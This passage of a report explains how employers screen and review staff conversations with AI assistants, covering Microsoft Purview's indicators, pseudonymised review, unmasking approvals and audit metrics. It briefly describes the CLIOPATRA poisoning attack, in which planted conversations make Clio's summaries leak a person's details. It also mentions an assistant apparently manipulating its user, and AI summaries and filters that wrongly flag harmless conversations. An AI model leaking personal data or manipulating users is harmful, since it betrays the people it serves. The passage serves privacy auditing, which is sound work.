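Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Employers have also begun to study how their own staff use AI. Anthropic (2025) combined its engineers' usage data with a survey and interviews to learn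 how AI was changing their work.

Aggregate results can still reveal personal details. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that someone who planted conversations in the data could make the summaries reveal a particular person's details. Anthropic considers this impractical, partly because the planted text would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. An employer has more reason to worry, because it has much less traffic and its staff can add as many conversations as they like.

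### What Microsoft's AI policy detects

Microsoft Purview's "Risky AI usage" policy is a well-documented example of screening with human review. *Insider Risk Management empowering risky AI usage visibility and security investigations* (Borges, 2024) announced it for Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. Microsoft says the policy's indicators now also cover other AI services that an employer connects or that staff visit in a browser. Microsoft (2025) lists the policy as available in the Pentagon's version of its cloud.

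Microsoft names four indicators: entering a risky prompt in Copilot, receiving a sensitive answer from it, and the same two events in other enterprise AI apps. A prompt can count as risky because it contains sensitive information or shows risky intent. To detect visits to AI websites, the employer must also install a browser extension on employees' devices.

All indicators are off until an administrator selects them. Even then, the policy scores an employee only after a triggering event brings her into scope. Under a change described in Microsoft (2025), a risky prompt or a sensitive answer can be that event on its own.

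After that, more events in a day generally mean a higher score. Microsoft's example for file activity sets thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 events a day for low, medium and high impact. Optional boosters raise the score if the activity is unusual for that person, if they have an earlier confirmed violation, or if they are senior or handle a lot of sensitive content. A senior engineer could therefore score higher than a junior one for the same prompt. The software combines everything into one alert per person and rates it low, medium or high.

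The policy mainly finds sensitive data and attempts to misuse the assistant, and doesn't measure loyalty. It checks the assistant's answers for sensitive information but not for manipulation, so it would probably have missed what Owen's assistant was doing.

Purview's Communication Compliance indicators are designed to find grievances, although its AI policy isn't. They look for signs of stress at work, such as emotional outbursts and failure to take criticism, in Copilot chats as well as email and Teams. Microsoft offers these indicators for policies on data theft and data leaks, so a company could be searching Copilot for anger through those policies even though its AI policy doesn't. In California, that could break the law that takes effect in January.

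The policy can also import alerts from Purview's data-loss tools, but only those about email and stored files. It excludes data-loss alerts from Copilot, which a manager might reasonably expect an AI policy to include.

### Reviewing a flag step by step

Review starts with a written description of the behaviour the company wants to find, such as pasting restricted test results into a prompt. "Disgruntlement" is too vague for an analyst to know when to close a flag. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) suggests noticing every pattern of disengagement without treating every disengaged employee as a threat. But a company would have to search everyone's messages for signs of mood to notice every pattern. The description may also widen over time, which an auditor can detect by comparing the current version with the one the company approved. According to Microsoft,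 Purview can limit alerts to content the company has marked as a priority.

The software that then screens the conversations tends to make mistakes in patterns. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because those documents contain so much personal information. Purview can estimate how many employees would have crossed a threshold in the past ten days, so a company can adjust the threshold before switching the policy on. To find out what the software misses, an auditor can put invented conversations into a test account and count how many it flags.

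Before an analyst sees a flag, the software should replace the employee's name with a pseudonym. Microsoft Purview does this by default, using pseudonyms such as ANON2340, and also hides the person's job title and department. An employer can choose to show real names instead. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a change that lets analysts read flagged prompts and answers while the name stays hidden.

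The text may still reveal who wrote it, because anyone who works near Dana would recognise a complaint about her antenna design. An auditor could test this by asking analysts to guess who wrote conversations donated by volunteers. If they often guess right, the company should send flagged conversations to analysts at another site.

The analyst may need other records, such as whether the employee belongs to the project mentioned in the conversation. Software can fetch these under the same pseudonym. An analyst with access to everything may also open disciplinary files and pay garnishments unrelated to the flag, so the system should log which records the analyst opens and why. Purview can automate requests to the personnel office for information about an employee, but these requests reveal to that office that the employee is under review.

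When the analyst reads the conversation, she should read the original, not just a model's summary. Anthropic warns that its AI-written descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", for instance by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". It also advises letting the model answer that nothing is notable, because a model that must name a problem in every conversation will report problems that don't exist.

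Analysts may also be too busy to read properly. Microsoft reports that organisations face an average of 66 data-security alerts a day and have time to review 63 per cent of them. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* explains that analysts can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once. A batch of that size would suggest to an auditor that nobody had read the alerts, unless one faulty rule produced them all. An auditor can also have a second analyst review a random sample of closed flags and see how often that analyst disagrees with the original decision.

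If the analyst still has a specific suspicion after reviewing the text and records, she can ask to unmask the employee. Her request should explain what she could do with the name that she can't do without it. Someone outside the insider-threat team, such as a privacy officer, should decide whether to approve it. Purview makes unmasking a separate action that needs permission, but a company should check that its own procedures also require a second person's approval. An approver who never refuses, or who answers within seconds, probably isn't reading the requests.

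Auditors should also look for ways to bypass the approval. Purview investigators can search for an employee by name and get a report on up to 90 days of their activity, even if no policy covers them. Investigators should have to explain any report that isn't tied to a tip or case.

The reviewer then decides whether the matter belongs with security or with support. Microsoft's *Take action on insider risk management cases* notes that most alerts come from accidental actions, for which a reminder of the rules may be enough. Someone in distress may need the employee assistance program, which can usually help without a copy of the conversation. Purview has an optional task that notifies a manager when an employee has an alert, which could do harm if the conversation was about that manager. An auditor can check what each office received.

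A flag may have consequences before anyone reviews it. Purview can automatically block people with high risk scores from Copilot or confidential sites. An auditor should list the blocks that took effect before review and find out how many were mistakes.

The analyst then records the outcome and the reason. Purview offers two outcomes, benign and confirmed policy violation. Since a confirmed violation can raise someone's later scores, the auditor should check that overturned findings no longer affect those scores.

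Finally, the company should delete conversation text it no longer needs, including copies, which are easy to overlook. Purview can copy messages into a case file and create a Teams group for each case, and it archives the group when the case closes. Nobody can edit or delete Purview's case notes, so analysts should keep quotations and personal details out of them. To check that the text is gone, an auditor can pick ten cases that are past their deletion date and search for it.

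### One flag from start to finish

Dana tells the company's assistant that her manager has again presented her antenna design as his own and that she is sick of it. A competitor has offered her a job. She asks whether to take it, and what she could show the new employer from the antenna project.

The complaint and the job offer don't match any of the company's rules, but the last question matches a rule about sharing project material outside the company. The software flags the conversation under the code User 4471.

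An analyst at another site opens the flagged conversation the next morning. The assistant had told Dana that the design files belonged to the company and that she should discuss only what was already public. Dana had replied that she would bring her published conference paper. The analyst checks two other records under the same code: which files the user has opened in the past 30 days, and whether the user has copied any to a removable drive or personal account. All the files belong to the user's own project, and the user has not copied any of them.

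The analyst doesn't ask for the personnel file. A poor performance review would only suggest that the user is unhappy, which is already obvious. She doesn't ask for the user's name either, because she has no remaining questions that it would help her answer. She closes the flag as benign with a note: "Asked what could be shared with a new employer. Accepted advice to use published work. No unusual file activity."

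The review takes 25 minutes, and the company deletes its copy of the conversation 30 days later. Nobody tells Dana's manager, so the manager doesn't learn about the job offer from the security team. Nobody refers Dana to a counsellor either, since being angry with a manager who takes credit for her work isn't a sign of illness.

Dana could still copy the drawings next month, but that doesn't justify keeping the flag open, because the company would have better ways to detect it. For example, Microsoft explains that Purview has a separate policy for data theft by departing staff, which can be triggered by a resignation date in personnel records. If the analyst had found that User 4471 copied 200 drawings to a personal drive on Monday night, she would have had good grounds to request the user's name.

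### Measuring the program

A program can't count the insiders it never notices, but it can measure how it treats the people it flags.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flags that led to a confirmed problem, divided by all flags reviewed | Analysts can raise it by confirming trivial breaches |
| Time to closure | Median time from flag to decision, plus the age of the oldest open flag | Dismissing flags in bulk makes it look better |
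| Unmaskings | Number per 1,000 flags, share of requests refused, and share that ended in a confirmed problem | Analysts may recognise people without unmasking them |
| Referrals to support | Number offered and number accepted | A high number may mean that the program is searching for distress |
| Complaints upheld | Complaints upheld, divided by complaints decided | People who never learn of a flag can't complain about it |

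Purview already reports some of these figures, including the average time to resolve alerts. An average can hide a few cases that stay open for years, as some of the CIA's polygraph cases did, so a program should report the oldest cases separately.

The employer should also calculate precision for each rule. Suppose a rule for restricted pastes produces 1,000 flags, of which 600 are correct, and a rule for signs of preparation produces 500, of which one is correct. Overall precision is a respectable 40 per cent or so, but 499 of the second rule's 500 flags lead analysts to suspect someone wrongly.

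The company should decide in advance what result would make it switch a rule off. If analysts review 500 of a rule's flags and confirm no problems, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one flag in 160 is correct. It might accept that rate for a rule that screens the assistant's replies, but it would need a much better reason to accept it for a rule that puts employees under suspicion.
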